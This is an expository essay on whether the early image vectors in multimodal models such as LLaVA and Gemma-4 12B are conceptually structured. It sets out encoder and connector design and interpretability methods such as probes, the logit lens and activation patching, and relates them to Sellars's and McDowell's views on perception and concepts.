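# Whether early visual representations in multimodal models are conceptually structured, and what this means for reading their world models

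## How an image enters a multimodal model, and the question it raises

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, and sometimes sound, along with text, and usually answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. At its centre is a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text. A language model computes only with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so an image must be converted into vectors before the model can produce any text about it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of these networks, want to know what those first vectors contain.

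When a multimodal model receives a photograph of a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall, it cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. One patch shows part of the bicycle's frame, a diagonal band of red with a bit of brick in the corner. Is that patch's vector more like a record of how much red, green and blue there was and where, or more like "part of a red bicycle"? In the second case, it would have something in common with the vectors for other bicycles seen from other angles, and perhaps with the vector for the word "bicycle". The answer may well depend on which vector one picks, because the same patch has a long series of them as it passes through the network.

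The question resembles an old philosophical dispute about human perception. It also matters in practice, because someone checking how a model represents its surroundings might hope to read this directly from the vectors, without relying on the model's answers. How far that can work depends on how the vectors are structured.

### A patch that passes through an encoder

LLaVA, an open research model, is a good first case because its design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues built it by joining an existing vision encoder, which turns image patches into vectors, to an existing language model called Vicuna (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, takes images 336 pixels on a side (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

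The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is a version of OpenAI's CLIP that divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The photograph is 336 pixels on each side, so it becomes a grid of 24 × 24 patches, which gives the 576 vectors that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports for this model. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the patch on the bicycle frame starts out as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers that record only color.

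Then it goes through the encoder's layers. A layer is one stage of computation: it takes in a set of vectors and puts out an updated set. CLIP's encoder has 24 of them, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. They differ from photograph to photograph, whereas the network's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed, stay the same. Inside each layer an operation called attention moves information between patches. For patch *i* the network computes a weight *a*ᵢⱼ for every patch *j*, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds to the vector of patch *i* the mixture

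Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ

where **v**ⱼ is a transformed copy of the vector of patch *j*. When *a*ᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that patch *i* "attends to" patch *j*. After a few rounds of this the vector for the frame depends on the wheels, the handlebars and the wall too. What comes out at the top is a vector of 1,024 numbers that still belongs to one square of the grid but can reflect the whole picture.

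That vector does not yet fit the language model, whose word vectors are longer and have a different layout. A learned map called the connector bridges the gap. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix, and Liu and colleagues write it as

**H**ᵥ = **W** · **Z**ᵥ

where **Z**ᵥ stands for the encoder's output, **W** for the matrix and **H**ᵥ for the result. LLaVA-1.5 has a slightly richer connector, two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes: 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in, and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out. (The longer vectors belong to the larger of the model's two versions.) Each of the 576 results is an image token, the vector that stands for one patch inside the language model. The connector handles every patch separately, so all the mixing between patches up to this point is the encoder's work.

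In the first stage of training, Liu and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model, leaving their parameters unchanged, and adjusted only the connector's numbers, **W**. They used 595,000 images with captions and adjusted **W** to make the correct captions more probable. In the second stage, they trained the language model as well as **W**, but kept the encoder frozen. LLaVA's training therefore never altered CLIP's vectors. It trained the connector to convert them into a form that a model of written language could use.

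The image tokens enter the language model in one sequence with the vectors for the words. In LLaVA they come before the written instruction, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. Most language models use causal masking, which lets each position in the sequence attend to earlier positions but not to later ones. If the photograph comes before the question "What colour is the bicycle?", the vectors for the words can draw on the image tokens, but the vectors for the image tokens are the same whatever the question is. This depends on the image coming first, and when Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA, they placed the image before or after the opening question at random. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, loosens the masking rule for images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how it divides an 896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens,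 which can then attend to one another in both directions.

### A patch with no encoder

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that most multimodal models still have a pretrained encoder. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) list several research models, including Fuyu and SOLO, that instead feed image patches to the language model almost raw. Google released a widely available model of this type, Gemma-4 12B, in 2026. Other Gemma 4 models have a frozen encoder of up to 550 million parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12B model instead has "a single large matmul", a matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters.

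The bicycle's frame takes a much shorter path here. The patches are bigger, 48 by 48 pixels, so each one is 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. One linear map turns these into a vector of 3,840 numbers, the same length as the model's word vectors. The map is linear in that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with weights that do not depend on the picture. The model then adds a code for where the patch sits in the image. Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* explains that this code comes from two learned tables, one for horizontal position and one for vertical. The model looks up a row in each table and adds both rows to the patch's vector.

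"One linear map" is a slight simplification. Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), the documentation for a public implementation, lists several rescaling steps and a second, smaller linear projection at the end. The reported count of 35 million parameters seems to leave out that projection, since the large matrix (6,912 × 3,840, about 26.5 million) and the two position tables (about 8.6 million) already add up to that total. These extra steps matter little for the present question, because two linear maps with only a rescaling between them are not much more powerful than one, and neither moves information between patches.

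Grootendorst, who works at Google DeepMind, stresses that the module processes each patch in isolation. When the frame's vector reaches the first layer of the language model, it depends only on that square's pixels and position. A red diagonal band could belong to a bicycle, a playground slide or a road sign, and if the square does not show which, the vector cannot encode it. The band can therefore be identified as part of a bicycle only later, inside the language model's 48 layers. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* accordingly describes the language model as taking over the visual processing.

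A linear map from 6,912 numbers to 3,840 must lose information. At least 3,072 independent directions of variation among the pixels have no effect on the resulting vector, and training determined which ones. Even this first step is therefore selective, and what it keeps depends on what the model had to learn.

According to Hugging Face, image tokens inside the language model can attend to each other in both directions, while text still follows the causal rule. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard order as text, then image, then sound, so image patches can also attend to the words before them. (Hugging Face's usage example puts the image first, so the order is partly up to the user.) Harwath and colleagues tested whether the early layers make any use of this access to the text. They ran the same tests on a second encoder-free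 model, Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which passes each 40-by-40-pixel patch through a small four-layer network before it joins the text.

### Two senses of "pre-linguistic"

The term "pre-linguistic" is ambiguous when applied to early image vectors. It can mean that a vector occurs before the language model's layers, or that the network learned to produce the vector without any text.

CLIP's image vectors are pre-linguistic in the first sense, because they are computed before the language model processes anything, but not in the second, because language shaped them during CLIP's training. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions, adjusting it until the vector for each image lay close to the vector for its own caption and far from those for other captions. SigLIP, Google's encoder of the same family, also learned from images and their captions. Language's influence on the vector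 for a single patch may be indirect, though, because CLIP's training compares captions with one summary vector for the whole image, not with the vectors for individual patches.

DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learned from images alone. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared it with CLIP and SigLIP by attaching each encoder to each of three language models and training only the connector. DINOv2's output is pre-linguistic in both senses, but the connector's output is not, because the connector was trained on captions, which averaged 167 words each. So even with a text-free encoder, the image tokens reach the language model through a connector that text has shaped.

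In an encoder-free model, a single matrix separates the patch vector from the pixels, yet language still shapes that vector through training. In the encoder-free models that Chen and colleagues trained, the training error counts only the prediction of text, so an image token gets a learning signal only when text attends to it. Training therefore adjusts the first matrix to make it more useful for predicting words. Gemma-4 12B, which Google DeepMind trained from scratch as a single model, probably learned its matrix in a similar way.

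None of these systems has the opposite combination, a vector inside the language model that text did not shape, because the language model's own layers learned from text. Comparisons of caption-trained and image-only encoders provide evidence about how much training history affects what the vectors contain.

### Representations, concepts and the justification of belief

Interpretability researchers commonly use *representation* to mean an activation or a pattern of activations that varies systematically with something in the input and that later stages of the network can use. This standard is easy to meet, so the red band in the photograph has a representation almost everywhere in the network, from the first matrix onward. An *early* representation of an image is a vector in the encoder, at the connector's output, or in the first layers of the language model. A claim that holds at one of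 these places may fail at another.

A concept is a general way of classifying things that can recur across many thoughts and support inferences. Someone who has the concept of a bicycle can think that this is a bicycle, that her bicycle needs new brakes, and that bicycles have no engines. If she learns that something is a bicycle, she can infer that it has wheels. When researchers say that a network has a concept, they normally mean that it has a functional counterpart of this, such as a state that recurs across very different pictures of bicycles, and perhaps across the word as well, and that has suitable effects on what the network does next. A network could have such a state without having concepts in the full sense that people do.

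Philosophers came to this topic through the problem of how an experience can justify a belief. A woman sees the bicycle and believes that there is a red bicycle by the wall. Asked why she believes it, she says she can see it. Her experience seems to be a reason for the belief and not merely its cause, whereas a knock on the head could cause the same belief without justifying it. If the experience comes before any concepts apply, so that nothing in it amounts to "that is red" or "that is a bicycle", it is hard to see how it supports one belief over another. If her concepts already shape the experience, it can support the belief, but what she sees depends partly on what she has learned, so her experience may not be an independent check on her beliefs. Infants and animals make the problem harder, since they evidently see a good deal while having few concepts or none. Wilfrid Sellars, the American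 philosopher whose work began the modern dispute, used the term "the Given" for something that would solve the problem, namely something the senses supply that can justify beliefs without depending on learned concepts. This problem is about persons, and asking the same question about a layer in a network relies on an analogy that needs its own defence.

### Three instruments

Researchers can't tell by looking at a list of 3,840 numbers whether the numbers mean "bicycle", so they rely on indirect methods. Three of these methods supply most of the evidence.

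The *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To look for bicycles at a given layer, they would run many photographs through the network, record the activation **h** of each patch at that layer, and label each patch by hand or from an existing dataset as bicycle or not. Then they fit a vector of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

*p*(bicycle) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

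comes out high for the bicycle patches and low for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a quantity such as brightness they leave σ out and fit the number directly. The test is how well the probe does on photographs that played no part in the fitting. Researchers keep the probe linear on purpose. A powerful classifier could work out from raw pixels what is a bicycle, and its success would reveal little about the layer; a weighted sum can pick up only what the layer already presents in a simple form. A brightness probe and a bicycle probe may both succeed on the same vector, and what such a success proves is a matter of dispute.

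The *logit lens* needs no labels and no training. At the very end of its computation, a language model multiplies its last vector by a matrix **W**ᵤ that has one column for every entry in its vocabulary. This yields a score, or logit, for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix ahead of time, to an activation from some earlier layer:

**z** = **h** **W**ᵤ

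The entries with the highest scores in **z** serve as labels for the activation. For a patch in Gemma-4 12B, the lens turns 3,840 numbers into about 262,000 scores, and we check whether "bicycle" or "red" comes near the top. Krojer and colleagues describe a lens as a kind of unsupervised linear probe, because its matrix comes from the model and not from labelled examples. They also name two weaknesses. The labels can only be vocabulary entries, many of which are word fragments, and the method tends to work best in late layers, whose activations resemble the ones that **W**ᵤ normally receives. So if the lens returns gibberish for an early image vector, the vector may have no meaning that words could express, or the lens may be wrong for that layer.

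Probes and lenses find out what an observer can extract from an activation. The network itself might make no use of it. *Activation patching* gets at use, by intervention. (The name has nothing to do with image patches; to patch an activation is to overwrite it.) Suppose there is a second photograph, identical except that the bicycle is blue. The researchers run the model on the red bicycle and save the activations at some layer. Then they run it on the blue one, overwrite the activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the computation continue. With *m* for some measure of the output, such as the probability of the answer "red", the effect is

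Δ = *m*(blue photograph, with activations from the red one) − *m*(blue photograph)

A large Δ means that what the researchers swapped affects the answer. Harwath and colleagues use a version of this method to find where the mixing of text, image and sound begins to matter. They run each of the three separately through the early layers, combine the activations at some layer *L*, run the remaining layers on the combination, and compare the answers with those of an ordinary run. A small Δ is harder to interpret. If the researchers overwrite the vector of a single patch on the bicycle's frame and the answer is still "blue", that vector may not have encoded the color, or the neighboring patches, which still show a blue bicycle, may have been enough to produce the answer.

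## Sellars: sensation without concepts is not yet knowledge

The woman who sees a red bicycle by the wall seems to know that it is there without working it out from anything else. In the early twentieth century, many philosophers thought that such knowledge rests on sense data, items such as red patches that a person senses directly even when she is mistaken about what is in front of her. On this view, sense data support everything else she knows about the world and need no support themselves. Wilfrid Sellars attacked this view in three lectures in London in 1956, published as *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He treats it as one example of a much more widespread error, which he calls the Myth of the Given.

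### Three claims that cannot all be true

A sense datum is a particular thing, such as this red patch. What people know, however, is facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. Anyone who wants sensing to count as knowledge must therefore connect the two, and Sellars shows that the classical theorists did so at the price of holding three inconsistent claims:

- Sensing a red item entails knowing, without inference, that the item is red.
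- The ability to sense such items is unlearned.
- The ability to know that something is thus-and-so is learned.

Suppose a newborn baby senses red. She needed no training for this, according to the claim about unlearned sensing. If sensing red includes knowing that something is red, she also knows a fact about what kind of thing is in front of her before she has learned to sort things into kinds, which contradicts the claim about learning.

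All three claims are attractive. Nobody thinks that babies must learn to feel pain. Knowing that a thing is red means classing it with other red things, which most empiricists think requires acquired concepts. Without the link between sensing and knowing, sense data could not be a foundation for knowledge.

Sellars gives up the link between sensing and knowing. On his view, sensing red may be necessary for seeing that something is red, but it is not itself knowledge. He also denies that there is an inner red item to be sensed, and holds that there is only a state of the perceiver. He thinks the other ways out have unacceptable consequences. If sensing is learned, sense data have little to do with ordinary itches and afterimages. If knowledge of kinds is unlearned, empiricists lose one of their central commitments. A nativist, who believes that some concepts are inborn, can accept this last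 consequence, so the triad on its own is more of a problem for empiricists than for nativists.

Sellars argues that people confused sensing with knowing because of illusions. People sometimes seem to see a red triangle when there isn't one, and they can't tell from the experience itself that they are mistaken, so ordinary seeing seems too unreliable to be a foundation for knowledge. A *sensation* of a red triangle seems safer because it isn't the kind of thing that can be false, but that also means it can't be true. Being unable to be false therefore doesn't make a sensation a foundation for knowledge, any more than it makes a bruise one.

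### What stands behind "this is green"

Someone who thinks knowledge has foundations can appeal to simple reports instead of sensations. For example, a man looks at a leaf and says "This is green". Sellars agrees that the man did not infer this, but denies that he could know it while knowing nothing else.

For Sellars, the report "This is green" carries authority because other people can infer from it that something green is there. But a device that played a recording of those words whenever green light fell on it could be just as reliable as a speaker, and nobody would credit it with knowledge. Sellars therefore also requires the speaker to recognize the authority of his own report, which means knowing that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions. For that he needs the concept of green, some idea of what he is doing when he makes the report, and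 some grasp of which conditions are standard.

This seems to lead to a regress. To know that his reports are reliable, the man needs evidence from earlier observations, and those would have needed still earlier ones. *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* answers that he must have the evidence *now*, but the early episodes did not have to be knowledge when they happened. As a small child he said "green" in front of green things without knowing that they were green. Today he remembers that they were green and that he called them so, and he can cite this as evidence of his reliability.

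For Sellars, calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and others can challenge it. Observation reports still support general beliefs about the world, but those beliefs also support the reports' standing. A person can revise any report or belief, though not all of them at once.

The requirement that knowers recognize their own reliability is the most contested step. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman think a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about that process. On this view, dogs and two-year-olds can have knowledge, which Sellars's condition seems to rule out. The disagreement affects what we can conclude from a linear probe. When a probe recovers "green" from a layer of a network, it shows that the layer's activations vary reliably with the presence of green things.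 By Sellars's standard, that alone is not knowledge, just as the talking device's reliable responses are not.

### The categorial Given

Someone could grant that sensing isn't knowing and still believe that the senses deliver a world already sorted into kinds, so that a learner only has to attach the words. The Sellars scholar James O'Shea calls this the categorial Given. Sachs, in *In Defense of Picturing*, cites Sellars's own image for it, in which the structure of the world presses itself on the mind as a seal does on melted wax.

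Sellars thinks the picture is tempting because adults project their own awareness of colored objects in space onto a child first encountering language. They think of her as a traveler in a strange forest at night, who sees the trees dimly and will soon make them out. This assumes that she is already aware of things and kinds. She also can't get the concept of red by noticing what red things have in common, because noticing it *as* a common feature already requires the concept. She can respond differently to red and blue things long before she is aware of them as red or blue. From this Sellars draws the strong conclusion that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts depends on language, a view he calls psychological nominalism.

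That conclusion raises a difficulty, which Sachs takes from Hutto and Satne. A child learning to speak must pick out which sounds and gestures are alike. If that requires concepts, and concepts require language, she can never start learning. Sachs answers that she has inner representations that track her surroundings without being concepts, and he finds a theory of them in Sellars's own work.

The argument also suggests a caution about networks, though Sellars never made it. If an encoder's vectors for patches of bicycles lie close together, the encoder responds to bicycles in similar ways. A researcher who concludes from this alone that it has the concept of a bicycle, because bicycles are a kind and that kind has shaped its vectors, repeats the mistake about the wax. She still has to find out whether the grouping functions in any of the ways a concept does.

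### Sensations as causes

Sellars denies that sensations are knowledge, but he still includes them in his account of perception. He tells a story about a community that talks only about public objects and behavior, until a genius named Jones proposes that perceivers have inner states called impressions. They are meant to explain why a thing can look red and triangular to someone when it is neither, and why someone can seem to see a red triangle when nothing is there. Impressions are theoretical entities, like molecules in a theory of gases, and Jones postulates them because they explain what people observe. He later trains his fellows to report their own impressions directly.

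Impressions resemble and differ from one another in ways that parallel the similarities and differences among the colors and shapes of visible things. Orange is more like red than like green, and the impression of orange is, in an analogous way, more like the impression of red than the impression of green. An impression of a red triangle has a place among impressions that corresponds to the place of red triangles among visible things, though the impression itself is neither red nor triangular.

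Impressions are part of what causes people to think and speak about the world, and they guide thought without being reasons for it. Sellars allows that impressions connect the word "red" to red objects, although the word refers to the objects and not to the impressions.

### The robot and its map

In "Being and Being Known" (1960), in a passage Sachs quotes at length, Sellars uses an imaginary robot to describe a more elaborate kind of inner structure. As the robot moves around, it emits high-frequency radiation, much as radar does, and records on a tape what the reflections reveal about the layout of its surroundings and its own body. It derives further entries from these by deduction and induction, and built-in "resolutions" turn the contents of the tape into movement. Sellars puts words like "observations" and "inferences" in quotation marks because an engineer can describe the whole process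 without them. The engineer can say that the patterns on the tape gradually come to correspond to the robot's surroundings, and that the robot gets around better as a result.

Sellars calls this correspondence *picturing*. Write *s*(*a*) for the state on the tape that corresponds to a thing *a*. The tape pictures a relation *R* between things, such as being to the left of, if there is a relation *R*\* between states such that

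*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *R*\*(*s*(*a*), *s*(*b*))

for the things the robot has recorded. *R*\* need not look anything like *R*. "To the left of" could correspond to "has a smaller number in the third column".

Taken alone, this condition is too easy to meet. Given enough marks on a tape, someone can find *some* relation among them that fits almost anything. Sachs, in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, therefore stresses Sellars's comparison with gramophone records. The grooves correspond to the music because of the way machines cut records and play them back, and without that process they are just scratches. Sachs also cites a definition from Morgan and Piccinini that requires, in addition to structure, that information flow from the thing to the state that represents it and that the system be able to deal successfully with the thing by manipulating that state.

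The match can also be imperfect. Animal senses discard a lot of information, so Sachs thinks a compressed music file is a better comparison than a record. Different things may then share a state, and the "if and only if" weakens to "only if". The same would apply to Gemma-4 12B, whose first matrix loses some of the information in each patch.

A state on the tape pictures its surroundings through its causal and structural relation to them. Sellars contrasts picturing with *signifying*, his name for meaning something or making a claim about it. He denies that meaning is a relation between a word and a thing. For him, the sentence "'Rot' means red" conveys that the German word has the same role in German that "red" has in English. That role includes what leads speakers to use the word and what they may infer from it. A word signifies by its place among other words and actions, under rules by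 which people criticize one another.

Picturing and concept use often go together. Sellars thought that picturing continues after a thinker acquires concepts, and the robot's tape contains the results of its inferences as well as its scans. Sachs argues that some inner events must be part of a map and part of a rule-governed system of symbols at the same time. Otherwise reasoning would not affect what a person does, and perception would not affect how she reasons.

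### Maps in many dimensions

Paul Churchland, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Sellars, found a mechanism for picturing in neural networks. If a layer has 1,024 units, its activation for any input is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, with one axis for each unit. The distance between two such points **x** and **y** is

*d*(**x**, **y**) = √ Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

Training changes which inputs a network represents close together. A network that has learned to recognize vehicles may place bicycles in one region, motorcycles in a neighboring one, and buses further off. Churchland regards the whole arrangement as a map. Sachs explains that its resemblance to the world is second-order, meaning that it holds between the whole system of representations and the features of the world, not between a single point and a bicycle. Sellars's impressions similarly parallel colors only as a system.

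Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that this does not explain what the map is about. To say that two people have similar concepts, Churchland must say that their points lie in similar positions, but positions are comparable only if the axes are the same in both heads. If the axes count as the same because both stand for, say, brightness, then the theory has assumed what it was meant to explain, which is how a state comes to stand for something. But if they are matched without regard to what they stand for, having the same coordinates does not show that two people have similar concepts.

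Churchland replied in 1998 that the axes don't matter, because one can compare distances within each space. For every pair of inputs, one measures the distance between their points in network A and the distance between their points in network B, and checks whether the two sets of distances correlate. He relied on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained small networks to classify colors from differently coded inputs and found that the distances agreed closely.

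This answers the question about axes well, but it explains less well what a map is about, because maps of different things can have the same shape. A ring of points, each closest to its neighbors, might represent hues or the months of the year. A larger, less regular map could fit fewer territories, but geometry alone never quite rules out all but one. Sellars's account handles this problem better than Churchland's. Sellars requires that the pictured objects cause the picture, which ties the map to one territory, and he never claimed that picturing supplies meaning.

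### The Sellarsian reading of a multimodal model

Sellars died in 1989, so applying his work to LLaVA is an inference. When LLaVA's encoder processes the photograph of the bicycle, its patch vectors correspond in structure to the scene. The scene caused these vectors, by way of the camera, and later layers use them to produce an answer. But no vector in the encoder functions as a claim that there is a red bicycle by the wall, because none serves as a premise or is revised when someone produces evidence against it. If anything in the system does, the place to look is further on, where "bicycle" is connected with "wheels" and "brakes" and where a user's objection can change the reply.

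The claim that early vectors picture the scene is different from a weaker reading on which they are the model's sensations. Sellars's sensations are unlearned, whereas training has set every parameter that produces these vectors, and CLIP's training used captions. A map, however, can be learned, and a mapmaker's interests can decide what goes on it, without making it a set of assertions. Evidence that language has influenced early vectors would therefore count against treating them as sensations, but not against the claim that they picture the scene.

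The reading is weak in two places. The robot moves, scans again and corrects its tape, and Sachs considers this feedback essential to picturing. A model that answers one question about one photograph gets no such correction from the scene, and its error signal during training came from text. A system that acts on what it sees and then looks again is much closer to the robot.

The other weakness concerns the phrase "without claiming anything". A map that puts the bicycle on the wrong side of the door is wrong, which a bruise cannot be, and a state that can be wrong about the scene seems to represent the scene as being a certain way. Sachs concedes that such standards of accuracy may be best understood as semantic, though he separates them from the semantics of public language. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher influenced by Sellars, goes further and makes such mapping the basis of intentionality,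 with evolutionary history setting the standard of success. If we accept this much, the early layers have some kind of content, and the remaining dispute is whether that content is conceptual.

### Are the sensations idle?

John McDowell, who holds that perception already involves concepts, has called Sellars's sensations "idle wheels". *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness* (deVries, 2011) reconstructs his reasoning. If something that stands between the world and a person's beliefs about it can justify those beliefs before she has learned anything, it is the Given again. If it is merely a cause, it cannot help explain what entitles her to think of her beliefs as answering to the world. Sensations, as Sellars conceives them, are merely causes, so an account of that entitlement doesn't need them.

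In defense of sensations, deVries first points to errors that careful people make. Some misperceptions are errors of judgment made in haste, but a person can have an illusion or a hallucination however attentively she looks. DeVries explains such cases by a sensory state that normally occurs with, say, a red ball but now occurs without one. In blindsight, the reverse case, people report correctly on things of which they have no visual awareness. DeVries admits that this argument for separate sensations would have no basis if perception never went wrong in these ways. He also denies that sensations would cut perceivers off from the world by coming between them, since a person can see the street through a clean window even though the window is a causal link between her and the street.

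His other argument responds to McDowell on justification. Empirical knowledge requires distinguishing observations from other beliefs, and trustworthy observations from untrustworthy ones. We can't draw these distinctions in advance. A person can see that an ice cube is pink, but she can't see its coldness or its tendency to melt. We need a theory of the senses to explain why, and to tell in which conditions her reports are reliable. For deVries, sensations never serve as evidence for a particular belief, but they help explain why some beliefs deserve to count as observations.

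I think this only partly answers the charge that sensations are idle. It gives sensations a role in the theory of knowers, but McDowell was asking what they contribute to the knower's own standing. deVries connects the two with a principle he takes from Sellars, that whatever justifies our claim to experience an objective world must show up in the causal workings of perception. Someone who rejects that principle can leave the study of sensations to science and keep McDowell's objection.

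The defense is stronger for a network, because an outside observer is already asking about the mechanism. When a multimodal model calls the red bicycle blue, the error may come from the early map or from how later layers processed it. A probe for color on the encoder's output can help distinguish the two. If the probe also outputs "blue", the error probably arose in the encoder. If it outputs "red", the color was still available at that point, and the next places to check are the connector and the language model.

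## McDowell: concepts are already at work in perception

John McDowell accepts Sellars's attack on the Given. Sellars left sensation outside the space of reasons, as a mere cause, but McDowell argues in *Mind and World* (1994) that experience belongs inside it, because a person's concepts are already at work when she sees.

Where Sellars asked how an observation can amount to knowledge, McDowell also asks the more basic question of how anyone's thinking can be about the world at all, whether or not it is true. The woman who thinks there is a red bicycle by the wall may be mistaken, but her belief can be mistaken only if its correctness depends on how things are by the wall. In a 1999 lecture published in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000), McDowell suggests that philosophers often feel this difficulty only dimly and mistake it for a worry about scepticism.

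### An excuse is not a justification

The difficulty comes from two thoughts that are hard to give up. One is that thinking about the world must answer to experience, so what the woman sees can count for or against what she thinks. The other is that an experience is a natural event, a matter of light and nerves, and a mere event can't count for or against anything. If both were right, nobody's thoughts would be about the world, which is absurd, so they can't both be right.

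Defenders of the Given hold that experience can justify beliefs even though it is free of concepts. McDowell replies that such experience could only excuse a belief. He compares the believer to someone whom a tornado has dropped in a place from which she has been banished. She is not to blame for being there, but she still has no right to be there. Similarly, if a bare impact on the senses forces a belief on someone, she may be blameless for holding it but have no reason to think it true. A reason has to imply the belief or make it more probable, and McDowell thinks such relations hold only between things with conceptual content.

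Donald Davidson held that only a belief can justify another belief, and that experience merely causes some beliefs. McDowell objects that a person's beliefs would then be constrained only by one another. They might fit together perfectly, but nothing would explain why they are about bicycles, or about anything. Davidson replies that an interpreter can work out what someone's beliefs are about only by assuming that most of them are true, so a whole system of beliefs can't be disconnected from the world. McDowell thinks this reply addresses only whether the beliefs are true. It takes for granted that they have content, which is what needed explaining.

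### Seeing as passive thinking

McDowell's own solution is to deny that natural events must fall outside the space of reasons. We can make sense of an event by bringing it under a law, as physicists do, or by asking what speaks for and against it, as we do with a person's decision. McDowell agrees with Sellars that these are different kinds of understanding, but he doesn't think it follows that only the first applies to nature. A child who learns a language acquires what McDowell calls a second nature, a set of abilities, including responding to reasons, that are as natural to her as walking. Her seeing can be both an exercise of those abilities and an event in nature.

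On this account the woman takes in that there is a red bicycle by the wall, which is something she could also judge. She does not first receive a colored expanse and then apply concepts to it. McDowell borrows here from Peter Geach, who modelled judgements on sentences. Someone who judges that the bicycle is red exercises her concepts of red and of bicycle together, much as the words are joined in the sentence. McDowell in turn models experience on judgement. When the woman sees the red bicycle, the same concepts are joined in the same way, but by the scene rather than by her.

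Because experience is passive, it can persist even when it contradicts what we believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Her experience has the content "this line is longer", but she rejects that content.

Legg (2018), in *Peirce and Sellars on Nonconceptual Content*, explains how McDowell answers the worry that an experience so much like a judgement would lose its color. The paper uses McDowell's own metaphor of a line with the space of reasons above it and everything else below. Sellars's sensations lie below the line, but McDowell puts even the visible blueness of a tie above it, which is why he called those sensations idle wheels.

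It matters a good deal what makes these abilities conceptual. McDowell says that they would not count as concepts at all if they operated only in experience. They count because they belong to a network that the person uses to adjust her thinking. She can wonder whether the evening light makes the bicycle look redder than it is, or whether she is looking at a reflection. (Critics also object that people see far more shades than they have concepts for, to which McDowell replies that a concept can be as specific as "that shade".)

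### The revision of 2008

McDowell withdrew two assumptions in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008). The first was that an experience has propositional content, the kind a that-clause expresses, such as *that there is a red bicycle by the wall*. The second was that the content of an experience includes everything the perceiver can know from it without inference.

Against the second, McDowell gives the example of seeing a bird and knowing, without working it out, that it is a cardinal. Someone next to him who has never heard of cardinals may have an experience just like his, so the concept of a cardinal need not be in the experience. McDowell knows what the bird is because he can recognize cardinals, and he brings this ability to what he sees.

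Davidson's criticism counted against the first assumption. If an experience had the content that things are a certain way, it would be hard to deny that having the experience is already taking things to be that way, which would make the experience another belief.

McDowell now says that an experience has *intuitional* content, using Kant's word for the way an object is present to the senses. The experience presents the bird's color, shape, size, position and movement together as features of one object, and he suggests that it may also present the bird in the form proper to an animal. But this content doesn't yet have the structure of a claim. To judge that the bird is red, a person has to separate its color from the whole and combine it with other contents. McDowell calls the result *discursive* content.

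McDowell still holds that the experience is conceptual. Following Kant, he says that whatever unifies the parts of a judgement also unifies the parts of an intuition. On his view, every aspect of an intuition has a form that would let it become the content of a concept, even if the person has no word for it and never picks it out.

The 1994 version suggests looking inside a network for a state that amounts to "there is a red bicycle by the wall". Under the 2008 version, it would be enough for the vectors to bind a color, a shape and a place together as features of one thing, ready for later layers to use. A logit lens that finds no "bicycle" in an early vector is therefore poor evidence against the 2008 version. But "ready" can mean too little, since a powerful classifier can find a bicycle even in raw pixels, which have no conceptual form. A fair test has to specify what extracts the concepts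 (presumably the model's own later layers) and how much computation it may use.

### Does a reason have to be conceptual?

McDowell's revision may have undermined his original argument. Gersel, Jensen and Thaning, in *McDowell's new conceptualism and the difference between chickens, colours and cardinals*, argue that the case for conceptual experience in *Mind and World* depends on an account of justification they call the Comparison Model. It suits the 1994 picture, on which one could compare a judgement with an experience and find the judgement's content there. The cardinal example doesn't fit this model, because McDowell knows without inference that the bird is a cardinal, yet nothing in his experience has that content. If a judgement can be justified without matching content in experience, it is no longer obvious why experience must have conceptual content for any judgement to be justified.

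Tony Cheng thinks McDowell should give up the claim that experience is conceptual. Experience would still have content, since it would still present the world as being some way, but that content would be nonconceptual. Johan Gersel, one of the three critics just mentioned, replies in *Separating McDowell's Two Myths of the Given* (2024) that this halfway position is unstable. Gersel is not persuaded by the objections to conceptual content, but he argues that if they worked, they would work equally well against nonconceptual content. That leaves McDowell to either keep his conceptualism or follow Charles Travis, who denies that experiences have any content.

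The thing by the wall looks like a red bicycle, but it also looks like a good replica of one and like a bicycle in red light. Travis holds that the look doesn't determine which of these the thing must be for the experience to be correct. On his view, seeing only presents the thing to the woman, and she takes it to be a bicycle. This objection to content doesn't depend on whether the content is conceptual or nonconceptual, so retreating from one to the other would not help.

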